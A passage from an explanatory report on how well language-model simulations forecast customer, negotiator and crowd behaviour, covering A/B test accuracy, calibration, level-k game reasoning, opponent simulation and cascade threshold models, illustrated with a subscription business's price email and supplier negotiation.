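| Method | Agreement with the recorded direction |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| Always guessing that the new version wins | 57% |
| Running the same real test again | 69% |
| Simulated customers | 70% |

The 69% is an estimate of how often two runs of the same test on real customers would agree on the direction of an effect. It is low because the effects were small compared with the noise. If each run finds the true direction with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.69 gives p ≈ 0.81, so even someone who knew every true direction would have matched the recorded results only about 81% of the time.

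A good forecast therefore had little room to stand out from a bad one. The simulation also tended to predict that the new version would win. Most new versions did win, so this tendency raised its score without requiring any knowledge of the particular test. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation could distinguish good versions from bad ones.

The simulation did worse at predicting decisions. The researchers classified each test as launch, harmful or inconclusive, based on the probability that the new version was better. The simulation and the real test led to the same decision 41% of the time (standard error 6 points), close to the 33% expected from choosing among the three at random.

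The main reason was that the simulation exaggerated effects. Its estimates were off by several times the size of a typical real effect. Simulated effects that large rarely look inconclusive, so the simulation repeatedly showed clear winners and losers where the real tests had shown neither.

#### Correcting the size

Hut and Masoero reduced this error using data the company already had. They first simulated a period before each test, when every customer saw the old version, and left each customer's real clicks from that period out of the profile. They then compared the simulated clicks with the real ones and fitted a curve that converts simulated clicks into realistic click rates. This method, Platt scaling, is a standard way to correct overconfident probabilities. They then simulated the test itself and used the same curve to correct the answers.

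An invented example shows why this shrinks the effect. Suppose that customers whose simulated copies click turn out to click 3% of the time in reality, and the rest click 1% of the time. The new banner then raises simulated clicks from 30% to 50%:

- Old banner: 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%
- New banner: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.0%

The correction shrinks a simulated effect of 20 points to 0.4 points. Hut and Masoero tried it on 16 tests. After they subtracted the noise in the real results, the squared error was about 77 times smaller with the correction, which means the typical error was roughly nine times smaller.

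In the example, the correction shrinks the simulation's preference for one banner, whether that preference is right or wrong, but can't change which banner wins. When real effects are tiny, almost any method that pulls overly large forecasts towards zero will reduce the error a lot, so the 77-fold figure is little evidence of whether the simulation picks better banners.

The subscription business could do the same. It would simulate an ordinary month when it sent no news about prices, compare the simulated cancellations with the real ones, and apply the resulting correction to the forecasts for both drafts.

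#### Personas from behavioural data

Benomar and colleagues, also at Amazon, got better scores on their 40 tests. They used a language model to turn months of anonymised customer activity into personas with likely demographics and shopping habits. Their best setup was right on 15 of the 20 click tests (75%) and 16 of the 20 subscription tests (80%).

The benchmark was easier, though, because the researchers started with more than 50 click tests and 40 subscription tests and removed those whose real result was ambiguous. That is a sensible way to test whether a simulation has any skill, but an agent can't know in advance which of its own choices will have clear results. The 75% and 80% scores also come from the best of four question formats, which the researchers compared on these same tests, so the scores would probably drop somewhat on new ones.

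The source of the personas mattered too. Profiles built from public e-commerce data did about as well as those from the platform's own records, scoring 70% on clicks and 90% on subscriptions. Profiles built from film ratings scored 65% and 60%. For clicks, personas of very active customers beat a more representative set by 75% to 60%, but with 20 tests per measure, that gap is only three tests and may be luck.

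### Why clicks are harder

Part of the gap in accuracy between forecasts of survey responses and forecasts of clicks comes from how researchers measure accuracy. The Nature study reports correlations across hundreds of effects of very different sizes, and a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the large ones roughly right. Hut and Masoero count how often a model predicts the direction of an effect correctly, including for effects so small that the real test could barely detect them.

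Small effects make the real results unreliable as well. Suppose two banners have true click rates of 1.00% and 1.05%, and each is shown to 10,000 people. In about 36% of such tests, the worse banner would get more clicks and a perfect forecaster would look wrong.

But clicks may really be harder to simulate. Survey participants have to read a message before answering a question about it, while shoppers may never look at a banner. A language model processes every word in its prompt, so a simulated shopper is unusually attentive. Hut and Masoero found that their simulated customers responded more decisively to differences between versions than real customers did, which they see as a basic mismatch in low-stakes choices.

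The price email has the same problem. If draft B reduces cancellations by 5 points among people who read the email, and only 40% of subscribers read it, the reduction across all subscribers is 2 points. The business knows how many people opened its past emails, so the agent should use that number instead of assuming everyone reads to the end.

Missing context also makes forecasting harder. In a survey experiment, the model gets the message and the question, which make up most of the situation. A shopping profile doesn't include the customer's mood, what they came to the site to buy, or what else is on the page. Vivalt's forecasts did well on many outcomes outside surveys, possibly because the study plans supplied much more context than a short persona does.

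Finally, people write far more online to state and defend their opinions than to explain why they scrolled past a banner. A model may therefore predict what sounds appealing rather than what people actually do. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, found that headlines with a question mark tended to get fewer clicks than other headlines for the same article. A small open model, asked which headline it would click on as a reader, preferred the ones with question marks. Claude Opus 5.5, which picked the better of two headlines from the news site Upworthy 72% of the time, predicted the direction of this effect correctly but underestimated its size by more than half.

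Some behaviour may hardly depend on the text. Jung and An also tried to predict how long people would watch short videos, and no text-only forecast did much better than chance.

If the training text is part of the problem, models trained on behaviour should do better, and so far they seem to. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) report 84% accuracy on 318 website tests for a model fine-tuned on browsing data, compared with 62% for the best general-purpose model, but they work for the company that built the fine-tuned model.

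### The right draft with the wrong margin

The forecast for the two emails gave draft B an advantage of 2 points, or 400 customers, worth $4,800 a month. Here is what that forecast would mean if it were wrong in the ways that researchers have observed:

| If the forecast difference is | Real difference | Customers kept | Revenue per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 2.0 points | 400 | $4,800 |
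| A little too large, as in Vivalt's study (slope of 0.86) | 1.7 points | 344 | $4,128 |
| Twice too large, as with GPT-4 on surveys | 1.0 point | 200 | $2,400 |

Draft B wins in every row, so the error in the margin doesn't matter if the two drafts cost the same to send.

Now suppose the explanation in draft B will prompt questions, and the business would have to pay $3,000 a month for extra support staff to answer them. Draft B still saves money overall in the first two rows, but in the third the business loses $600 a month by choosing it, even though the simulation ranked the drafts correctly by cancellations.

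Halving every forecast would not solve this, because current models exaggerate less than GPT-4 did and some simulations underestimate effects. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), GPT-4o-mini predicted that phrasing an Upworthy headline as a question would lower its click rate by 0.045 percentage points, but the actual drop was 0.116 points.

It is more useful to work out how large a difference would change the decision. Here it is $3,000 / $12 = 250 customers, or 1.25 points. The forecast of 2 points is 0.75 points above that, and the median error in Vivalt's study would be about 1.3 points for an outcome like this one. The business can reasonably choose draft B if it costs nothing extra, but it shouldn't hire support staff based on this forecast alone.

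## Forecasting a counterparty who plans and adapts

Most of the 20,000 subscribers will read the price email, react and move on. The purchasing manager of the company with 300 accounts is a counterparty whose reply depends on what they expect the business to do next. The manager will also remember a discount given this year, which makes a threat to cancel more likely next year. The agent's actions therefore change the expectations it has to forecast.

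People's expectations of an AI affect how they act toward it, even when those expectations are wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) paid 72 students to play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate, but both models had picked 50.

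People may also treat an AI system worse than they treat each other. In an online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), players of two-person economic games became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. So if the real counterparty knows it is dealing with an AI agent, the simulation needs to include that knowledge.

### Best response and level-k reasoning

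A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what they expect the other side to do. If P(b) is the probability that they give to the other side's action b, it is the action a with the highest value of:

expected payoff(a) = sum over all b of P(b) × payoff(a, b)

Level-k reasoning describes how many steps of "what will they think I will do?" a player takes. A level-0 player ignores the other side and picks the obvious option. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

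The 11–20 money request game makes these steps easy to count. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives 20 more. The obvious request is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and each further step lowers the request by one. The expected payoff from asking for n is:

n + 20 × P(the other player asks for n + 1)

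Arad and Rubinstein, the economists who designed the game, had 108 students play it. The table shows the students' choices, as reported in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025), next to the Nash equilibrium, in which each player is best-responding to the other. The last column applies the formula to the students' choices.

| Request | Level | Students | Equilibrium | Average payoff against the students |
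|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% | 16.2 |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

In equilibrium, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average, so nobody gains by switching. Players in equilibrium would choose 15 or 16 half the time, but only 7% of the students chose either number, so an agent that assumed perfect rationality would have forecast their choices badly.

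Business decisions show similar departures from theory. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues repeated with language models, a manufacturer tells its supplier how much demand to expect. In standard theory, the supplier ignores this message because the manufacturer benefits from extra capacity and so has a reason to exaggerate. But human suppliers tend to build more capacity when the message is more optimistic.

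### What language models choose

Manning and Horton had GPT-4o play the 11–20 game 1,000 times without further instructions, and it asked for 19 87% of the time. An agent that used this as its forecast of people would ask for 18 and expect 18 + 20 × 0.87 = 35.4 shekels. Against the students, it would have earned 20.4, barely more than the 20 it could have had for certain. Asking for 17 would have earned 23.0.

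Other models of that period made similar choices. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the game 1,000 times each. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5 spread its answers more widely than people do. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also did not change their answers when a rule change made 20 more attractive. The same change had raised the share of students asking for 19 from 12% to 47%.

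Gao and colleagues then tried common fixes. They gave the models the demographic details of 143 Americans, but the answers became no more varied. When they gave the models three sample answers with reasons, the models copied the samples. Access to the original paper on the game brought two GPT models closer to the human distribution, but a clear difference remained. Only a version of GPT-4o they had trained on the students' published choices and reasons matched the students. That match is little evidence of how the model would do in a different game.

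Some of the errors were misreadings of the rules. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, sometimes assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. Current models are much less likely to make that mistake, but understanding the rules better doesn't make a model more like a student who stops after two or three steps of reasoning.

Good results on famous games can also mislead. When Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the games' instructions, the models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the guessing game from the start of this section, but close to 0% of the time for the 11–20 game. A model that plays a textbook game as people do may have been trained on descriptions of how people play it, but its training data will not include this year's negotiation with the purchasing manager.

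### Prompts built from a theory

Manning and Horton got much better forecasts from the same GPT-4o by telling it how far ahead to think. They wrote ten prompts, nearly all based on level-k reasoning. One was "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and another told the model to pick among the lower numbers at random. They ran each prompt 100 times and looked for the mixture that came closest to the students' choices:

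forecast = w₁ × (answers to prompt 1) + … + w₁₀ × (answers to prompt 10)

The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47% of the total weight, one that ranged from level 0 to level 5 received 34%, and the one for random low numbers received 11%. The prompt "You are Homo Economicus" received none. With these weights, the distance between the simulated and human distributions fell from 2.7 to 0.3, on a measure where 0 means identical.

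A model can easily fit the choices of 108 students by accident, so the researchers also tested deliberately implausible alternatives. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17" fitted the students' choices perfectly once weighted. They failed on two variants of the game in which people choose differently, because their picks stayed the same under the new rules. The level-k mixture cut the error on those variants by 84% and 71% without any adjustment.

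The main test used games that were almost certainly not in any model's training data. Manning and Horton defined 883,320 variations with different ranges, bonuses and rules, drew 1,500 at random, and recruited people to play them once each. On average, the level-k mixture gave the choices people actually made 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium did, and only 1.22 times as much as giving every option an equal chance would. The mixture improves forecasts of strangers' choices but still leaves a lot of uncertainty about what any one person will do.

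The two studies are easy to reconcile. Both found that an unguided model gives nearly everyone the same depth of reasoning, and Gao and colleagues found that giving personas an age and income doesn't fix this. People in this game differ mainly in how many steps of reasoning they take, so the personas have to differ in that too. Personas may be unnecessary when only the overall level of cooperation matters. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that calibrated models matched that level without them.

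Useful prompts for the purchasing manager would describe bargaining habits. One simulated manager takes the first price as final, another assumes that every supplier is holding back a discount, and a third asks what the business will do if the threat fails. The business can set the weights using its records of past renewals, then check them on renewals of a different kind.

### Looking several moves ahead

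A negotiation has more than one move, so the best opening offer depends on what happens after the reply. With lookahead, an agent simulates the rest of the conversation before it speaks:

1. It proposes several different offers.
2. For each one, a model plays the counterparty and replies.
3. The agent simulates its own next move, then the next reply, until the two sides agree or give up.
4. It makes the offer that led to the best result.

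Liu, Wang and colleagues at Google Research built a system of this kind in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026). In one of their games, a seller whose item cost 43 negotiates repeatedly with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. Before each move, the agent drafts five strategies. A second model, given the record of all earlier negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits, then plays the opponent in a simulation of the rest of the negotiation under each strategy.

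Using a simulated opponent raised the average reward in all twelve combinations of model, game and role reported for Claude, Qwen and Llama models. Letting a model think for longer without one sometimes lowered the reward. The simulated opponent became more accurate as the history grew.

Errors add up when an agent simulates several replies ahead. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in an offer's simulated value is at most the sum of the errors in the replies still to come. If four replies remain and each simulated reply puts up to 5% of the probability in the wrong place, the value can be wrong by up to 20% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes, or $200 in a negotiation over $1,000.

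Their simulated opponent is also designed to be optimistic, favouring the agent when the real opponent's response is uncertain. This encourages the agent to try new things in a game it will play 20 times, but it is a bad choice when negotiating a single important contract.

An accurate forecast is useless if the agent ignores it when choosing what to do. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), model negotiators that received information about their partner beforehand were right more than 70% of the time, by the middle of the conversation, about what the partner cared about. The final price still depended mostly on who had named the first price.

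Asking a model to predict the counterparty's move before asking it to choose its own can help. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested Jev, a model that scores listed options without writing out reasoning. In games where the option with the best average payoff was wrong, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, choosing much as if its rational opponent moved at random. When the researchers first asked Jev what the opponent would do, then included its answer in a new question, it chose correctly 94% of the time.

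### Tests on people and tests on other models

The opponents in the last three studies were all language models or imaginary rational players. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), is one of the few recent studies that tried a similar idea on people. In it, 195 people played two games against GPT-4, ten rounds each. GPT-4 chose its moves directly with some participants, and with the others it predicted the person's move before choosing its own.

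In one game, the players prefer different options but earn nothing unless they pick the same one. Without a prediction step, GPT-4 tends to keep choosing its preferred option, even when it can predict that the other player is alternating between the options. When GPT-4 predicted the other player's move before choosing its own, the players matched more often and the participants earned about 0.7 points more per round, where a match is worth 7 or 10 points. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player scores more by betraying the other, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The prediction step led to slightly more cooperation in this game but no detectable change in participants' scores.

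That is encouraging, but it is only one step of lookahead with two options. An earlier, more ambitious test on people came in 2022, when Meta's system Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Cicero predicted the other players' moves and planned its own moves and messages around them. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average. Meta had trained it on a large archive of human Diplomacy games, and few businesses have a comparable record of their suppliers' behavior.

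In this field, "human evaluation" can mean that people rated an agent's offers rather than negotiated against it. For *ASTRA* (2025), a negotiating agent that optimises its offers, six experts rated the strategic quality of offers taken from simulated negotiations.

Models and people bargain differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o could earn as much as people did, but it did so by making concessions that the other side was likely to accept, whereas people held to what they thought was fair. The model's agreeableness probably comes partly from post-training. An agent that rehearses against such a model may learn to push for terms that a person would reject as an insult.

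### A threat that works once

Suppose the subscription business rents servers and renews the contract every quarter for $10,000. Its agent considers telling the supplier that the business will leave unless the price drops to $9,000 by Friday. This would be a bluff, because no other supplier is ready. If the supplier waits, the business will renew on Monday at the full price, and the delay will cost the business another $500.

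Serving the business costs the supplier $7,000 a quarter. Accepting the demand therefore earns it $2,000, while waiting earns $3,000 if the business stays and nothing if it leaves. Let q be the supplier's estimate of the chance that the business would really leave. The supplier's best response is to accept if:

2,000 > (1 − q) × 3,000, which means q > 1/3

In the first quarter, the supplier doesn't know this customer's habits and puts q at 50%. Waiting is worth $1,500, so it accepts. Over the next few weeks, its sales staff learn that the customer never asked a competitor for a quote, and q drops to 10%. Waiting is now worth $2,700, so when the same letter arrives in the second quarter, the supplier doesn't accept by Friday.

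The agent could have offered to pay each quarter in advance for a 6% discount, which the supplier would gladly accept both times.

| Savings for the business | First quarter | Second quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, according to a one-round simulation | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Threat, in reality | $1,000 | −$500 | $500 |
| Payment in advance | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |

A one-round simulation shows the letter to a simulated account manager, who accepts. It predicts the same response in the second quarter because the prompt contains nothing new. Its first-quarter forecast is right, but it recommends the worse policy.

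Counting past behaviour doesn't help either, since the supplier has accepted one threat out of one. The method of Liu and colleagues builds on fictitious play, a classical procedure that forecasts each action from how often the opponent has taken it before. A version with added randomness does about as well as the best single choice in hindsight over many rounds, but here there are only two. That comparison also takes the opponent's actual moves as given, so it doesn't account for how the supplier would have behaved if the agent had never bluffed.

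To catch the problem, the agent has to simulate the quarters in order. After the simulated supplier accepts, the agent records what the supplier will have seen and could have found out by the next renewal. It then asks the simulated account manager how likely the business is to leave and, in a separate call, what the manager would do. It also simulates the offer to pay in advance over the same two quarters and compares the totals.

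*TradeWar* (2026), a simulation of trade talks between AI agents, includes a simple way to track such changes. Each agent keeps a short profile of its counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and tendency to concede, and updates it based on what the counterpart signs and delivers, so a friendly tone can't make up for a broken promise. The server supplier will form a similar profile of the business, which is the one the agent most needs to simulate. The business saved $1,000, but the supplier no longer believes its deadlines, including any real ones.

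### When the counterparty is an AI agent

The supplier may also be using an AI agent to answer these letters. If so, the buyer's agent should simulate a language model with a seller's instructions instead of a human account manager. Tests of models against other models then become direct evidence of how the supplier might respond. Because the first price had a strong influence in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, the buyer's agent should use most of its simulations to test the opening offer.

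An AI counterparty may also refuse to cooperate after a betrayal for longer than a person would. Akata and colleagues found that after a partner betrayed GPT-4 once, it never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 was more willing to resume cooperating when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, so an agent that has missed a payment by accident should probably say it was an accident.

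Learning from experience is less predictable. When Liu and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times with the full history in view, most pairings did no better at the end than at the start. The supplier's agent might therefore keep falling for the same bluff until its owner reads the logs and rewrites its instructions, after which a forecast based on its past behaviour would no longer be reliable.

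If the agent doesn't know which model it faces, it should rehearse against several, giving them different plausible instructions. Gao and colleagues found large differences between models, and even between languages for the same model. An offer that performs best against all of them is safer than one that does very well against a single model.

Automated counterparties that follow fixed rules are the easiest to forecast. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) includes one that claims to have made its final offer but gives in after two firm rejections. If the agent negotiating with it also follows fixed rules, running the negotiation twice, with and without one revealing sentence, shows exactly how much the agent loses by saying it. With a language model in the negotiation, the same comparison gives only an estimate.

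The other agent may be running a reaction check too. Simulating its simulation adds another layer of guesses, each with its own errors. It is usually better to pick an offer that still works if the other side predicts it perfectly, such as the offer to pay in advance rather than the bluff.

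## Forecasting how a reaction spreads through a group

The forecast that about 200 subscribers would post publicly about the price email came from asking each persona separately, so it leaves out everyone who would complain only after seeing those posts. To include them, the agent has to let the personas read and answer one another in a multi-agent social simulation. Such simulations are good at finding ways a complaint could spread, but there is little evidence that they can estimate how likely each one is.

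### How a simulated social network runs

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, built an imitation of X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit that can hold up to a million simulated people. A run goes like this:

1. The researchers create the people. Each has a name, a self-description, some past posts and a list of accounts they follow.
2. Somebody publishes the post that sets things off. For the price email, this might be an angry subscriber's screenshot.
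3. The clock moves forward by three minutes, and the program activates some of the people, based on how likely each one is to be online at that hour.
4. A recommender system picks posts for each active person. On the imitation of X, some come from accounts the person follows and others from strangers with similar interests.
5. The language model gets the person's description, their feed, and a memory of what they have seen and done. It chooses one of up to 21 actions, such as liking, reposting, commenting or doing nothing.
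6. The program saves the action, which changes what other people will see, and the clock moves forward again.

Large runs are expensive, and designers save money by making most simulated people inactive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that designers have to trade off computing power, running time, the number of simulated people and the accuracy of each one. The million-person run of OASIS took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors to simulate 60 time steps. Ordinary members each had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so about 55% of them (0.99⁶⁰) would never have acted.

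To compare OASIS with real data, Yang and colleagues took 198 posts that had spread on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. They recreated those users from their real profiles, follow lists and hours of activity, and released the same posts. They then measured how many people took part, the length of the longest chain of sharing, and the largest number of people at any one step of the spread.

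The simulated curves were off by around 30%. The number of people involved and the widest point were about right on average, although the researchers acknowledge that cascades that are too large can cancel out ones that are too small. The chains were clearly too short. Yang and colleagues suspect that their recommender system handles famous accounts well but handles ordinary users who pass things on badly. That would matter for the subscription business, because a complaint about its email would probably start with an unknown customer and pass from friend to friend.

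The simulated people were also more likely than real people to follow an early dislike. When a Reddit comment started with one dislike, they tended to add dislikes or hold back likes, while real users tended to push the score back up. When a comment started with one like, the two groups behaved similarly. The model was Llama 3 8B, which is small and now old, so current models may do better.

A newer model would not fix the lack of information about customers who rarely post. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) argues that language models are less reliable at predicting the behavior of users with few past posts, who are the majority on most networks. Most of the 20,000 subscribers have probably never posted about the business.

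### Ten complaints or one

A simulation that is nearly right about every individual can still be badly wrong about the group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) explained why using each person's threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person joins in.

Suppose that ten customers use the business's online forum, where everyone can see every complaint. Here are two versions of the group:

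| | Thresholds of the ten customers | Average threshold | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Second version | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |

In the first version, Ana has a threshold of 0 and complains without any encouragement. Ben has a threshold of 1, so Ana's complaint is enough for him. Two complaints are enough for Chloe, three for Dev, and so on until all ten have complained. In the second version, Ben has a threshold of 2. He sees only Ana's complaint, so he stays quiet, and so do the other eight.

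Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general rule. A cascade reaches all N members of a group only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1:

number of people with a threshold of L or less > L

The second version fails at L = 1, because only Ana has a threshold of 1 or less.

If a simulation got nine of these customers right but put Ben's threshold one too high, it would forecast one complaint instead of ten. Suppose a simulation has a 5% chance of putting each customer's threshold one too high, and is otherwise right. It will forecast all ten complaints only if it makes no mistakes, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. So a simulation that is 95% accurate about individuals gets the group wrong about 40% of the time.

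Choosing the personas at random causes the same problem. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds from 0% to 99% are equally common. In a crowd of 100 with exactly that mix, everyone would riot. But if the crowd is a random sample of the city, there is a 51% chance that at most one person riots, because the sample lacks someone with a very low threshold. Similarly, a random set of 100 personas can be a fair sample of the customers and still miss the one whose reaction would set off the others.

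The outcome depends on the spread of thresholds as well as their average. In another of Granovetter's examples, thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters grows slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 just above that point. In most of the studies in a review cited by *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), simulated people varied less than real ones, so a simulation could forecast six complaints when the real customers would make nearly 100.

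Real people don't have such exact thresholds, and Macy and Evtushenko found that this can make large groups easier to predict. They reran the bell-curve example, but let each person occasionally act too early or too late. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the groups of 100. With a little randomness, everyone in every group was rioting within 25 rounds, because somebody always acted early and filled any gap between thresholds.

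This helps with forecasts about all 20,000 subscribers, but not with forecasts about the forum. Groups of ten remained very unpredictable even with the randomness. Randomness also made large groups less predictable when they had too few instigators. A cascade would normally fail in these groups, but a few people acting on a whim could start one.

### Measuring the thresholds of simulated people

The agent can measure how its own personas respond to other people's complaints before it runs a full simulation. Baumann and Starnini did this in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) for posts about migration, police funding and gun rights. They told a small open model, Mistral 7B, how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared a post, then asked whether it would share the post too. They asked 200 times for each combination of these two numbers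 and compared the results with full simulations of 1,000 accounts.

The measured responses closely predicted the simulated cascades, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach at least half of the network. But this worked only when the researchers recorded both how many accounts the model followed and how many of those had shared the post. When 2 of the 10 accounts the model followed had shared a post, it shared the post at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the model shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used one average response for each percentage usually overestimated how easily posts spread.

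Their analysis also shows where small errors matter most. Suppose that each extra complaint leads, on average, to g further complaints. An error of one complaint then grows to:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the final error is 2 complaints, and if g is 0.9, it is 10. As g approaches 1, the group approaches a tipping point and the calculated error grows without limit. In practice, the forecast switches between a few complaints and a very large number.

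All these results are about predicting simulated people, who may follow different rules from real ones. When simulated people run on Mistral had more contacts, a smaller share of those contacts had to act before they acted themselves. Baumann and Starnini cite evidence that for Skype users, this share did not seem to depend on the number of contacts. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention.

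Still, the measurement takes only a few questions per persona. The agent can ask each one whether it would complain after seeing no complaints, then one, two, five and ten. If the answers suggest the group is near a tipping point, the agent shouldn't trust any single forecast of the total number of complaints.

How a persona is written can change the outcome too. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Every persona described a strategic player who wants a high score, some in a paragraph and others in a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, players given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The gap was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point with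 DeepSeek V3.2.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 people who disagreed about regulating AI. Showing each person ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between people on the same side from 54% to 57%. Changing how much they remembered made no significant difference. The agent can't easily predict which details will matter, so it should vary the format, the feed and the model, and check which results stay the same.

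### Eight versions of the same music market

Even with a simulation that had none of these faults, the business couldn't predict exactly what would happen, because real groups can react differently to the same thing. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, with 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. They could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

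Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, and drew the same kind of people, so any differences between them came from chance, such as who arrived first, and from the influence of earlier choices on later ones.

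The same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. The songs that were most popular among participants who saw no download counts never did very badly, and the least popular never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the researchers strengthened the influence by listing the songs in order of popularity. Popular songs then took an even larger share of the downloads, and it became harder to predict which songs would be popular.

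Salganik and colleagues conclude that learning more about the songs or the participants would not remove this uncertainty. So even a perfect model of every subscriber would give a range of outcomes for the price email. The experiment was artificial, since people could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs. But they expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also play a part.

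The business will see only one outcome, so if it sends draft B and nothing much happens, it won't know whether a backlash was never likely or whether it was lucky.

### Simulating a graduation ceremony

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) is the most detailed account of a group simulation in practical use. The researchers worked with Carnegie Mellon University's emergency preparedness team for 16 months and built five versions of a simulation. The team already planned for storms, bomb threats and active shooters, mostly by discussing them and adapting the previous year's plans.

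In the first version, which was about online rumours, 100 simulated students received a lockdown announcement and passed on their own interpretations. The team saw little practical use for this simulation, even though rumours were a real concern for them and an obvious thing to simulate with a language model. In a real emergency, some conversations would take place in private channels and overseas, so nobody could check whether the simulated ones were realistic.

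The researchers and the team therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony, an event they could watch. The second version of the simulation had 500 students in a simplified stadium. The team immediately noticed that it lacked things such as aisles, bottlenecks, people with disabilities and the volunteers who direct the crowd.

The third version added these and had 3,000 people. In it, congestion built up well before the exits because students heading for distant exits ran into each other along the way. The team decided to show recordings to volunteers as part of their training for the 2025 ceremony.

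In May 2025, the researchers watched the real ceremony and found that their simulation had left out family and friends, who made up more than half of the people there. The worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them. The fourth version included them and had nearly 13,000 people, as many as the real event. GPT-4.1 generated the simulated people's destinations and what they told each other, while ordinary software handled their movement.

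The team compared this version with a normal end to the ceremony. It produced congestion in the right places and took about 20 minutes to empty the stadium, which matched their experience. This was a fairly weak test because the researchers had rebuilt the simulation after watching the same event, and its judges had helped to design it. Also, nobody was in danger, and people may move very differently when they are frightened.

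The researchers used the fifth version to compare possible changes to the evacuation plan. Moving the volunteers, one of the team's first ideas, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut by 23% the time it took for 80% of people to leave. A team member then suggested an exit behind the stage, but it was less efficient than the northwest one.

The team revised the guidance for volunteers so that they direct both nearby and distant groups when a threat is in one place, and wrote separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. The northwest exit had the most impressive numerical result, but it went to a feasibility review because it meant altering the stadium.

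The simulation's usefulness had little to do with its technical sophistication. In the first version, a language model simulated how rumours spread, but the team couldn't use the result because it couldn't check it. The third version was already useful for training, although it left out half the crowd. Its mistakes were useful too, because experts who hadn't thought to mention families or wheelchair ramps in interviews pointed out that these were missing as soon as they saw the simulation. The team could also change training and procedures quickly because it controlled them, whereas the police take charge during a bomb threat.

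Li and colleagues did not test whether the changes make an evacuation safer, and did not compare their system with a traditional crowd simulation without a language model. The study shows that a simulation can help a team plan, but the 23% is only a simulated result.

The subscription business could copy the process by first simulating its last price rise, then showing the result to the support staff who dealt with the real complaints and asking them what is missing.

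### What sellers offer as evidence

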